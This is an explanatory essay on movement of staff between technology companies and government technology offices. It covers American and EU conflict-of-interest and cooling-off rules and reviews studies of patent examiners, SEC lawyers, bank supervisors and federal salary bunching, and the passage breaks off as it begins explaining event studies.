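# Staff moves between technology companies and government technology offices, and their effects on policy

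## How people move between technology companies and government, and which rules apply

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between government posts and the industries those posts affect. Examples include a software executive who becomes a White House adviser and a competition official who leaves to work for a company with business before the competition authority. Banks, drug makers and arms manufacturers have exchanged people with governments for generations. Technology companies do so for much the same reason. A government that wants to buy, test or regulate a new technology needs people who understand it, and many of those people work for the companies that sell it. This dependence is unusually strong in AI, because a handful of companies build the most capable models and hold much of the practical knowledge of how they work.

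In 1961, the year before Congress passed the main American ethics statutes, President Kennedy told Congress that government needed "part-time experts to help deal with problems of increasing complexity" and that ethics laws that reached too far would needlessly hinder recruiting them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quoted the passage with approval in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026). The opposing concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Both concerns bear on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its tasks with its own people, money, information and authority. An office needs technical staff to judge an AI model, but if it borrows all of them from AI companies, it may judge the model as those companies would.

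People move between technology companies and government in three ways. Entry is a move from industry into government. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, chose the venture capitalist David Sacks of Craft Ventures to guide White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). Exit is a move from government into industry. In January 2022 a manager with more than 20 years in the European Commission's competition department left for a global law firm, and in July 2024 the same person became a senior manager for competition and regulatory matters at a multinational company. The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints against EU institutions, described the case in its *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns* (November 2025). The published text blacks out the company's name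 and line of business, so readers cannot tell whether it was a technology firm. Concurrent service means holding positions in both at once. An unpaid adviser to Meglena Kuneva, a European commissioner in the late 2000s, also did paid work for multinationals including Microsoft, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the arrangement.

### The offices on the government side

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), created by Congress in 1976, advises the president and coordinates federal agencies' work on science and technology. Its staff draft strategies and orders for the president to sign, but they cannot regulate companies themselves. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists mostly of outside experts who keep their jobs in companies and universities while they write reports for the president. The Center for AI Standards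 and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and works on ways to measure them. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and it relied on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models before release.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces many of them. Its AI Office enforces the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are used in chatbots. The office's officials can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules.

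Commissioners also take on special advisers from outside, some paid and some unpaid. According to the European Commission (2026), these advisers work about 25 days a year on average. Paid advisers receive one twenty-second of an official's basic salary, at one of three set grades, for each day they work. The 2026 list includes the law professor Anu Bradford, who advises on digital regulation and the geopolitics of AI, and Jim Snabe, special envoy for industrial AI from June 2026.

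These offices differ in how directly they affect decisions that cost companies money. A PCAST member with a conflict of interest can bias a recommendation that the president may ignore, but an AI Office enforcement official with the same conflict could spare a developer a fine. Ethics rules written for officials in general treat the two roles much more alike than their difference in power would suggest.

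### The American rules

Most of the American rules are in the federal criminal code, so an official who breaks them risks prosecution. The chapter *Revolving Doors* in Open Casebook, a collection of free law teaching texts, describes them as an attempt to regulate something the law cannot prohibit, "the gravitational pull of private sector employment".

The rules that apply to a person depend first on their employment status. Section 202 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a special government employee (SGE) as someone the government takes on for temporary duties, with or without pay, for at most 130 days, consecutive or not, in any 365-day period. An SGE may keep an outside job, and 130 days, about half a working year, allows for a substantial government role. Sacks took the White House post as an SGE. Lai and Lowenkron noted that the appointment did not require Sacks to sell assets or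 disclose them publicly, but that Sacks would have to stay out of matters that could affect those holdings.

Recusal is an official's duty to stay out of a decision in which they have a financial interest. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it an offence for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter while knowing that they have a financial stake in it. The official must also count the stakes of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organisation they serve as officer, director, trustee or employee, and any company with which they are negotiating or have arranged a job. An official who opens job talks with an AI developer must therefore stay out of decisions about that developer from then on, though merely hoping for an offer does not trigger this duty.

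Whether 18 U.S.C. 208 applies to an official's decision depends largely on the term "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) limits the term to decisions focused on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". The decision must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's financial interest. A regulation for meat-packing companies alone is a particular matter, but a change to health and safety rules for every employer in the country is not. By the same reasoning, a testing requirement for the few companies that train the largest AI models would probably count. A national AI strategy that reaches schools, hospitals and farms probably would not, even though it might be worth far more to someone who invests in AI.

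An official with a conflict can also ask for a waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the financial interest. For an ordinary waiver, the official must fully disclose the interest, and the person who appointed them must find in writing, beforehand, that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Sacks received waivers under this provision in 2025. In 1989, Congress added a looser test for SGEs on advisory committees, which requires the appointing official to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. An applicant with a large stake should fail the ordinary test but can pass the committee test if their expertise is rare enough, and in AI someone can nearly always argue that it is.

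Under either test, the person who wanted to make the appointment normally judges the conflict. For the president's own appointees to committees, the White House Counsel decides. Anyone may ask the agency for a waiver, but the agency can black out whatever freedom-of-information law lets it withhold. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules across the executive branch, can also exempt whole classes of small or remote interests by regulation.

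**Outside pay (section 209).** Only the government may pay a federal employee for government work, though a state, county or municipality may contribute. An offence has four elements: a federal officer or employee, a salary or a supplement to it, a source other than the United States, and payment *as compensation for* the government service. Both the recipient and the company that pays are liable. The Office of Legal Counsel traced the section's purpose to the principle that no official "should serve two masters". Employees may stay in a former employer's pension, health or stock-bonus plan. The section does not cover special government employees (SGEs) or unpaid officials, so a company may keep paying an executive's full salary while the executive works 130 days a year in government.

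For ordinary employees, the fourth element of section 209, whether an outside payment is compensation for government work, decides most cases. The government's Tech Force programme recruits technologists who take one to two years of unpaid leave from their companies, and company shares awarded to them earlier continue to vest during that time. In March 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel weighed six factors and concluded that this arrangement does not, on its face, violate section 209. It assumed that each recruit would stay out of matters affecting their own company.

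**After leaving (section 207).** A cooling-off period is a time after leaving office when the law bars certain jobs or contacts. The U.S. version, in section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, bars contacts. A former official may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if the official worked on it personally and substantially. If the matter was only pending under the official's responsibility during their last year in office, the bar lasts two years.

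Senior officials face a broader limit, which bars them from lobbying their old department on any matter for one year after they leave. It covers people paid at least 86.5 percent of the rate for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees, and anyone whom a private company has lent to an agency under the federal exchange programme. Cabinet members and other top officials must wait two years, and their ban extends to lobbying senior appointees across the executive branch. A special government employee (SGE) who served fewer than 60 days in the final year is exempt from the one-year limit.

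These rules do not stop an official from taking a job at a technology company. A former CAISI tester could join an AI developer the next day and advise it on how CAISI works, as long as someone else contacts the government. Congress chose to allow this when it wrote the 1962 law. The draft would have barred former officials from aiding or assisting anyone in a matter they had handled, but the House Judiciary Committee removed those words. The law does restrict behind-the-scenes advice in some narrower situations. For one year, former officials who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation may not use confidential information about it to advise others on those talks, and former senior officials may not help a foreign government to influence a federal decision.

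The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now chapter 10 of Title 5 of the US Code, applies when the executive branch sets up a group that includes outsiders to give it advice. The government must file a charter for the group, announce its meetings, open most of them to the public, make its papers available and keep its membership fairly balanced in viewpoint. The Act covers the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), but not single advisers or groups made up wholly of full-time federal officials. Agencies can also appoint committee members to represent an industry. Section 208 of Title 18, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, does not apply to these members because their acknowledged role is to speak for that industry.

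### The European rules

EU officials work under a single employment code, *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC), laying down the Staff Regulations* (1962). The current text, consolidated to January 2026, is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Each institution enforces the code on its own officials through staff discipline, and breaking it is not in itself a crime.

Article 11 requires officials to act solely in the Union's interest, take no outside instructions, and accept no outside payment without permission. Before hiring anyone, the institution must check for conflicts of interest, which candidates declare on a form. Article 11a requires recusal, as American rules do, but it also bars officials from keeping or acquiring an interest in a company that is subject to the institution's authority, or has dealings with it, if the interest might impair their independence. An American official with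 such a holding can usually keep it and step aside from the decisions it affects.

Article 16 differs even more from its American counterpart. For two years after leaving, a former official must notify the institution of any new job. If the job relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. It has 30 working days to decide, and if it does not reply in that time, the job counts as approved. Former senior officials may not, in principle, lobby their old institution for 12 months on matters they handled in their last three years. Each institution must also publish a yearly list of the cases it assessed. Any ban on a job must be necessary and proportionate, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to choose an occupation.

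In July 2021 the competition manager declared a possible conflict with the law firm, and the department took the manager off the cases involved. The Commission approved the move in October on conditions that included an indefinite ban on working on any case the manager had been responsible for, or any directly related case. It attached a list of those cases and updated it after the departure. By the time the manager joined the multinational in 2024, the two-year notification period had run out, so the Commission could not approve or refuse that move, but the case ban still applied. When the manager asked in November 2024 about a competition case missing from the list, the Commission replied that the ban covered it too. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration and called the Commission's approach robust. That seems fair, but the Commission considered the missing case only because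 the former official asked about it.

Special advisers get lighter treatment. The conflict rules in Articles 11 and 11a apply to them by analogy, according to a 2007 European Commission data-protection notice. The commissioner's private office submits three documents: the candidate's sworn statement that there is no conflict, a declaration of the candidate's other activities, and a statement of assurance signed by the commissioner or the head of the office. As in Washington, the politician who wants the adviser is among the first to vouch for them. The personnel department checks the papers and reports to the full group of commissioners, who make the appointment. The European Ombudsman, which has described these steps, recommended that commissioners sign only after the personnel check. The Commission answered that it already assesses conflicts from the start of the procedure.

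### Four ways a move could change policy

An official in a model-testing office might review AI models from several developers and join one of them two years later. Four mechanisms could connect the job to the reviews, with effects in different directions.

An official may go easy on developers that look like future employers. This career-incentive effect doesn't require a bribe or an explicit offer, only that the official knows who pays well and doesn't want to make enemies there. Section 208 applies only once job negotiations begin, which may be long after the hope of a job has started to influence the official.

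The prospect of a private-sector job could also have the opposite effect. Officials who expect to work for a company later have a reason to show their skill now, by finding flaws that others miss and mastering the hard cases. Economists call this the human-capital effect. On this account, officials do better work when they have good job prospects outside government, so a law that closed off those jobs would make their work worse.

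The remaining two mechanisms do not depend on what the official expected. Connection value is what an employer gains from a person's contacts in government, as distinct from their knowledge. Former colleagues return the person's calls, and the new employer learns early what an agency is planning. A company can gain the same advantage when its former executive joins an agency and old colleagues know whom to call. Cooling-off periods are mainly meant to limit this advantage.

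A shared outlook is harder to legislate against than a financial interest. Someone who has spent ten years at technology companies may sincerely believe that regulation slows useful products, or that only the largest developers can handle a dangerous model. Selling all their shares would not change that belief. The belief may also be right, since it may rest on things that outsiders don't know.

| Mechanism | Whom it favours | When it shows | What should weaken it |
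|---|---|---|---|
| Career incentives | Firms that might hire the official | Before departure, more strongly as a job comes nearer | Firms stop hiring, or the law delays the move |
| Human capital | No particular firm; the work gets stricter or more thorough | Before departure, most among officials with good outside prospects | Outside employers stop rewarding the skill |
| Connections | The firm that employs or employed the person | After the move | The contacts leave office |
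| Shared outlook | The industry as a whole, including firms with no tie to the official | From the first day in office | Colleagues from other backgrounds |

Some of these predictions are easy to tell apart. If a lobbyist's income drops when the politician they once worked for leaves office, the clients were paying for the connection, because the lobbyist's knowledge stayed the same. If an official treats every company leniently, including those that would never hire them, a shared outlook explains the leniency better than career incentives do. Other predictions overlap. An official who is tough on every company may be trying to impress potential employers or may simply be strict, and their decisions alone won't show which.

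### Why a later job proves little by itself

Accounts of the revolving door often claim that a person moved, that a policy followed, and that the move caused the policy. Public records usually show whether a person moved and what policy followed. The causal claim is harder to establish because companies choose whom they hire, and they may choose people who already agreed with them.

In a hypothetical agency, 100 officials rule on applications from companies. Fifty are lenient by conviction and approve 80 percent of borderline applications, while the other fifty are strict and approve 40 percent. No official ever thinks about a future job. The companies then hire 20 of the lenient officials and 5 of the strict ones, because they like working with people who share their views.

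| Group | Lenient officials | Strict officials | Average approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later hired by industry | 20 | 5 | 72% |
| Not hired | 30 | 45 | 56% |

The example assumes that the prospect of a job changed no decision, so banning the moves would not have altered any ruling. Even so, a researcher comparing the two rows would find that officials who went to industry had an approval rate 16 percentage points higher, which makes the jobs look like a reward for approvals.

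The same error could support the more flattering conclusion that the hope of a job makes officials rigorous. If the companies had hired 20 strict officials and 5 lenient ones, perhaps to learn how a tough examiner thinks, the hired group would have averaged a 48 percent approval rate, against 64 percent for the rest. That gap would be no evidence that the hope of a job makes officials stricter, because it would come from the companies' choice of whom to hire.

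A better comparison is between how the same official treated their future employer and how they treated other companies. In the example, this comparison would show no gap, since a lenient official approves 80 percent of everyone's borderline applications. If real officials approved 90 percent of their future employer's applications and 75 percent of everyone else's, general leniency could not explain the difference. The difference might still arise because an official honestly thought that company's products were better, and the company noticed and hired them for it.

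To tell whether convictions or career incentives explain officials' leniency, researchers need an event that changes job prospects but not convictions, such as a new cooling-off law or a sudden hiring freeze. If leniency falls when the jobs disappear, career incentives are the likely explanation.

Selection also makes it hard to tell how people who move from companies into government affect policy, because the government chooses whom to appoint. A president who already wants light regulation of AI will tend to appoint an investor who wants it too. Light regulation then follows the appointment, but it might also have followed if the president had given the same instructions to a career civil servant.

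## Officials later hired by the firms they oversaw: patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors

Patent examiners decide whether an inventor gets a patent, a temporary right to stop others from making or using an invention. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office handle applications from companies such as Google and General Electric, and many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) tested whether examiners had favoured the firms that later hired them. Of the main studies of exit, theirs is the closest to technology policy. It also compares decisions made by the same examiner, which removes much of the selection problem.

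### Comparing one examiner's decisions across firms

The patent office sorts applications by technology into small specialist groups, and each group assigns them roughly at random, so examiners cannot pick out the easy applications from a favourite firm. Examiners have a good deal of freedom in deciding their cases. A supervisor must approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call that approval mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors have cases of their own and the office rewards them for their group's output. Most examiners arrive straight from university. After two years they earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney at a law firm can start at up to $160,000.

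Examiners and law firms also know whom they are dealing with, because the cover sheet on the patent office's letters lists both the examiner and the filing firm. The sheet for Google's 1998 application on PageRank, the algorithm behind its search engine, lists the Virginia law firm Harrity & Snyder but not Google.

Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications from late 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them. They used the public register of licensed patent practitioners to find which firms departing examiners had joined. The patent office granted 63 percent of the applications. Examiners who later left for patent practice handled 7 percent of all the applications.

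Invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose that an examiner later joins law firm X, and that grant rates look like this:

| Share of applications granted | Filed by firm X | Filed by other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner who later joins X | 80% | 68% |
| All other examiners | 70% | 66% |

The examiner grants 68 percent of other firms' applications and the colleagues grant 66 percent, so this examiner is slightly lenient with everyone. The colleagues, who have no job waiting at X, grant 70 percent of X's applications, so X probably files slightly better ones than other firms. Adding two points for the examiner's leniency and four for the quality of X's applications to the base of 66 gives an expected rate of 72 percent for this examiner on X's applications. The actual rate is 80 percent, and the remaining eight points come from how this examiner treats X.

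Tabakovic and Wollmann used a regression with a separate term for every examiner and every firm. Examiners granted 8.5 percentage points more of their future employers' applications than those terms predicted, and up to 11.9 points more in versions with fewer adjustments. In relative terms, future employers got 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents.

Such a gap could still arise without any favour if the examiner admired X's work and therefore both granted its applications and wanted a job there.

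Several other patterns in the data are hard to explain by admiration, though. Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded applications from the firm that hired each examiner and looked at nearby firms, reasoning that someone who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other firms there. Examiners' grant rates were 5.0 points higher for firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in that city. The gap for future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in strong years, and there is no obvious reason for an examiner's opinion of a law firm's drafting to vary with national employment.

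Departing examiners tended to find work near where they had studied, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at how examiners treated law firms close to their old university. Examiners who later left the office granted these firms more patents, while those who stayed did not, which counts against simple loyalty to the area as the explanation. Because examiners choose a university before seeing any applications, the quality of the applications can't have created the preference.

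Patent quality also bears on the admiration theory. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured quality by forward citations, the number of later patents that cite a given one. If future employers had sent examiners better inventions, their patents should have attracted at least as many citations as others. If examiners had lowered their standards, the extra patents would have been weaker and reduced the average. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations.

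That drop is larger than the extra grants alone can explain. If an examiner grants about 76 of a firm's applications where 67 would be normal, roughly one patent in nine is an extra. Even if nobody cited the extras, average citations would fall by only about 11 percent. The grant and citation results may still be compatible, because the citation estimates have standard errors of around ten points, which leaves the size of the effect on quality less certain than its direction.

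Examiners also gave broader patents to firms that later hired them. Examination usually narrows a patent, adding about 65 words of qualification to its shortest independent claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the filing firm later hired the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann put less weight on this result because the digitised text of the claims contains many errors.

The same examiners seem to have done good work on other firms' applications. Their overall grant rate was about 4.5 percentage points higher than their colleagues', yet in a regression that separated out patents granted to future and prospective employers, their other patents received 6 to 9 percent more citations. An examiner can evidently be capable and still go easy on a few firms, showing both the career-incentive effect and something like the human-capital effect.

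The 22 firms that hired the most examiners were all law firms, not technology companies, and a company like Google gained only as the client of a favoured firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann think that no explicit bargain was needed, because a tacit understanding, or examiners' reluctance to annoy a possible future employer, would produce the same pattern in the data.

### Strict officials who got good jobs

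The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, also loses many lawyers to private practice, but there the evidence points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31 percent of the lawyers had left for private law firms. The study measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive is risky for anyone who wants a private-sector job, because it makes an enemy of someone influential.

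As a group, SEC lawyers who left for law firms had results similar to their colleagues', except that they won larger damages in cases that produced any. The differences were clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on the study's measure of that specialisation was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. These firms are the employers best placed to judge an SEC lawyer's work, and they hired the tougher ones, as the human-capital effect predicts.

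The study compares different lawyers, however, and specialist firms may hire the best ones, who would have won large damages even without the hope of a job. The result held when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for attendance at elite law schools, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving.

The distinction matters quite a lot for a cooling-off rule, although they also argue that it needn't matter for policy, since the departing lawyers did tougher work either way. If the hope of a job makes lawyers work harder, closing off the jobs would weaken the work of everyone already in office. If firms merely pick the ablest people, those already in office would work as before, but recruitment would suffer later.

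The study also could not detect a lawyer quietly letting a case drop, the easiest way to hide a favour, because the SEC does not publish the names of companies that it investigated and chose not to charge. As an indirect test, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, where the SEC probably had little choice about filing. They reasoned that any leniency in these cases would have to show up in the charges, but they found no sign of it.

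The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, does report signs of leniency given as a favour among lawyers based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, and in cases where defence firms employed more former SEC lawyers. Contacts should be most useful in those situations.

In a smaller set of 195 records from the same study, lawyers who had joined the SEC from private practice got much the same results as other SEC lawyers. However, research that the University of Texas described in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* found that officials favoured their former employers and that this favouritism faded over time.

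Bank supervisors provide less direct evidence for the human-capital effect. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 34,064 CVs from a professional networking site, all from people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, another federal bank regulator or a state banking department. They compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders each agency issued in each state and year. Departures to the private sector rose when an agency was strict, whereas they should have fallen if banks were rewarding leniency.

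The rise was small, and enforcement was about six times as strongly associated with people joining the regulators as with people leaving them. A simpler possible explanation is that a bank that has just received an enforcement order needs staff who understand it, and may hire a former supervisor whether or not that person was strict. Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "admittedly naïve" because it doesn't show what individual supervisors did, but they cite earlier work by Agarwal and co-authors, which found that state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings moved to the private sector more often.

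Strictness of this kind is not always good for the public. Lucca and colleagues use the term "regulatory schooling" for the idea that officials learn the rules in order to sell that knowledge later, and they note that this could lead officials to favour needlessly complex rules. The legal scholar Zheng proposes a related "market expansion" theory in *The revolving door*, in which officials use their powers to increase future demand for their own services. For instance, an official could design an audit of AI models so intricate that companies need help to pass it, and then leave to provide that help.

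Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that in the quarter after a financial firm hired a former regulator, measures of its risk fell and its risk-management activity increased. The changes were largest when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors financial risk. This is consistent with firms hiring for expertise, but a firm that had already decided to become more careful might also hire a former supervisor for that reason. Under either explanation, the result does not show how the recruits had treated those firms while in office.

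Of these three studies, the one on the SEC supports the human-capital effect most directly, because it uses data on named officials and their cases. Unlike the patent study, none of the three compares how an official treats a future employer with how the same official treats everyone else.

### What happened when the law made leaving costlier

Within-official comparisons still rely on later hiring to infer motives. The American cooling-off law allows a more direct test because it changes officials' job prospects at a salary threshold without changing their convictions. Officials whose basic pay reaches the threshold, $172,400 in 2021, are banned from lobbying their old department for one year. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) reasoned in *Closing the Revolving Door* that officials who valued a later career in industry would try to keep their pay below the threshold.

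Researchers obtained about 22 million federal payroll records for 2004 to 2021 through freedom-of-information requests. If the salary threshold had no effect, roughly as many people should earn just above it as just below it. A cluster of salaries just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, shows that people are avoiding it. In the agencies where bunching occurred, more than three times as many staff earned within $5,000 below the threshold as within $5,000 above it, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of an early draft.

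In the October 2023 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that salaries bunched just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. They estimate that 49 percent of staff at these agencies gave up about $6,400 a year to stay below the threshold, mostly by accepting fewer promotions and slower raises.

Evidence from the SEC supports this reading. The agency was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and its staff began to bunch only in 2014, when the restriction took effect. An oddity in federal pay scales would have produced a cluster in earlier years too. Staff who bunched were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists, whose work the ban restricts most directly.

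Officials can stay under a pay line without favouring any firm, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues also tested whether these officials regulated more gently. They first compared agencies and found that those with bunching imposed 8.9 fewer rules than the rest, and that their rules required less paperwork. This is weak evidence because such agencies differ from the others in many ways. For example, they tend to be more independent of the White House, and they oversee better-paid industries. The researchers stressed in an earlier draft, from July 2023, that bunching does not occur at random across agencies.

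The test inside the SEC is much stronger. The 2014 restriction reduced the outside prospects of attorneys above the line but not of those below it, and the attorneys above the line then increased their enforcement. The career-incentive effect would produce this result, since these attorneys now had less to gain from pleasing future employers. If the hope of a job had been driving them to work harder, their enforcement should have dropped. Sorting could account for part of the change, because attorneys who badly wanted a private-sector career now had a reason to stay below the line, which may have left a more enforcement-minded group above it.

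This result seems to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding, also at the SEC, that tougher lawyers got the specialist jobs, but both can be true. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed cases the SEC had already filed, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured enforcement activity more broadly, which can include whether a case is started at all. An attorney might go easy on industry by starting fewer cases but still prosecute those few aggressively. The studies also cover different periods, since deHaan's cases end in 2007, well before the restriction applied to the SEC.

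The size of the effects is much less certain than their existence. The estimates changed a good deal during 2023, as the researchers revised the paper:

| Draft | Agencies with bunching | Staff who respond | Pay they give up | Rise in leniency if the restrictions ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 13 | 32% | 5% | almost 3% |
| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | 15% | 1.3% |
| October 2023 | 33 | 49% | 7.4% | 1.7% |

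The paper's estimate of how many fewer forms these agencies require fell from 51 million to 9.5 million between its July and October drafts. But every draft found that officials avoid the threshold and that the agencies where they do so regulate more lightly. It helps to name the draft when quoting a figure from the paper.

### What this implies for cooling-off rules

Officials give up pay to avoid the one-year ban on lobbying, so the ban clearly matters to them. But it mainly restricts those who don't keep their pay below the threshold at which it applies. A longer ban gives officials more reason to stay below that threshold, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues expect a stricter rule to produce more bunching there.

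In a model of officials' career choices fitted to the payroll data, doubling the ban to two years would cut leniency by 0.5 percent and shrink the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13 percent. Both effects are tiny, partly because officials can adjust their salaries and former officials may advise clients behind the scenes anyway.

*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), a plain-language summary of the research, describes a more promising option. Doubling the chance that lenient officials are detected and reprimanded would halve leniency and reduce the labour supply by 4.1 percent. These figures come from a simulation, and no agency has tested the change. The simulation also assumes that supervisors can recognise leniency, which they failed to do at the patent office, even though a supervisor signs off on every grant.

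Opponents of longer bans mostly argue that they would make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 percent of people who began working for a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who began two decades later. The median stay was six years, and staff with graduate degrees stayed about two years less than others. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, they warned that restricting moves without other changes could make it even harder to find and keep good people. Although their results look like capture, Tabakovic and Wollmann also decline to recommend cooling-off periods, because a ban might discourage able people from becoming examiners and reduce the effort of those who do.

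If the model's estimate of 0.13 percent is close to right, the effect on recruitment is a weak argument against modestly extending the current American rule. It is a stronger argument against banning officials from taking industry jobs, which would restrict them far more than limiting contact with former colleagues. The average across the federal workforce may also hide large losses among people with scarce skills, since a machine-learning engineer with several private offers gives up more by accepting a ban than a typical civil servant does.

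Evidence on other cooling-off rules is mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little effect on state utility commissioners and state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examines state laws that make politicians wait before lobbying. It notes that a wait of a year or two may reduce the value of a politician's connections, but that the laws involve trade-offs.

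### Why the results differ between agencies

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by legal scholars, argues that whether such moves are desirable depends on the agency. That seems right, and the studies suggest some reasons.

One possible reason patent examiners and securities lawyers behave differently is how visible their decisions are, and to whom. A patent examiner's generous grant is one among a great many. The law firm that filed the application notices it, but hardly anyone else does, so the examiner can please a possible employer with little risk to their reputation. SEC lawsuits are public. The lawyers' names appear on the court docket and newspapers cover the larger cases, so defence firms across the country can judge a lawyer's skill by how aggressively they litigate. Decisions not to bring a case are about as hard for outsiders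 to see as patent grants. If this account is right, SEC leniency should be concentrated in those decisions, and the 2014 change in enforcement is at least compatible with that.

An official's later goodwill or knowledge is also worth more to a company when the official has more power. A patent examiner decides more or less alone, while the average case in the SEC study had more than two lawyers, and most cases end in a settlement that the defendant also has to accept. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found bunching mainly at agencies that can write rules without White House review and file lawsuits on their own authority. They also found that bunching grew by 6 to 10 percent in the agencies that Congress told to write hundreds of new financial rules after the 2008 crisis. In *A foot out the door*, a study of federal staff who become lobbyists, Bolton and McCrain similarly stress the policy expertise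 that staff gain in office and how close they work to political decisions.

Leniency helps an official's job prospects mainly where the future employer gains directly from the decision. A firm that files patent applications profits when they succeed, so it has reason to like a generous examiner. A firm that defends companies against the SEC profits from knowing how the SEC makes decisions, and strict enforcement brings it more clients, so a record of toughness need not hurt an SEC lawyer who applies there. A bank under orders to fix its controls wants someone who knows what the supervisor will accept.

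Officials who enforce the rules strictly may still share a narrow professional background. A legal researcher writing in ProMarket, an online publication connected with the University of Chicago's business school, traced the careers of lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division. Of those identified as working there in 2015, none had left for traditional litigation on behalf of shareholders suing companies. None of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had come from that side of the profession either. The article treats this as possible "cultural capture", which is similar to the shared outlook described in the previous section. Lawyers who expect to spend their careers defending companies may press each case hard and still have a settled view of which cases are worth bringing. Comparing departing lawyers with their colleagues cannot reveal an attitude that nearly all of them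 hold.

Timing may also explain some of the disagreement, because a study that averages over a whole career can miss favours near its end. deHaan and colleagues cite research on credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, which found that those who moved to a company they had rated were tough raters until their last year. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, is one of the few technology regulators with evidence on this, which comes from its commissioners' votes. Lucca and colleagues report that a 1986 study by Cohen found that commissioners who later took industry jobs voted with the industry more often in their final year. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite the same study as evidence against a pro-industry bias, and deHaan and colleagues add that a commissioner's party is hard to separate from the effect of a career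 in industry. The final-year pattern is still what the career-incentive effect predicts.

A government office that tests AI models has more in common with the patent office than with the SEC's trial lawyers on most of these counts. Its staff make technical judgements that outsiders rarely see, about companies that would gain directly from a favourable one and could pay several times a government salary. The method used to detect bias among patent examiners would be very hard to use there, because it needs many decisions by each official about many firms, close to random assignment, and public records that name the official. With a handful of developers and perhaps a few evaluations each per year, even a large bias would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Investigators would have to rely instead on records of who worked on which evaluation and when they began talking to the developer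 about a job.

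## What industry appointees and former officials are worth to companies

Studying how officials behave requires records of what each official decided, and offices that test AI models publish few of those. Researchers can often study what companies gain using public figures, such as share prices, lobbying fees and government contracts. If a company's shares rise on the day its director is nominated to a government post, even though it is losing someone it valued, investors evidently expect it to benefit. Most of the disagreement about these studies concerns why investors expect this, which the share price doesn't show.

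### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved on the day of some news, beyond what the movement of the whole market would explain. The researcher takes a stretch of trading days before the announcement and estimates how the share usually follows the market:

predicted return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's usual daily drift and b is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

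Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a drift of 0.02 percent and a sensitivity of 1.2, and the president nominates one of its executives on a Monday morning.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
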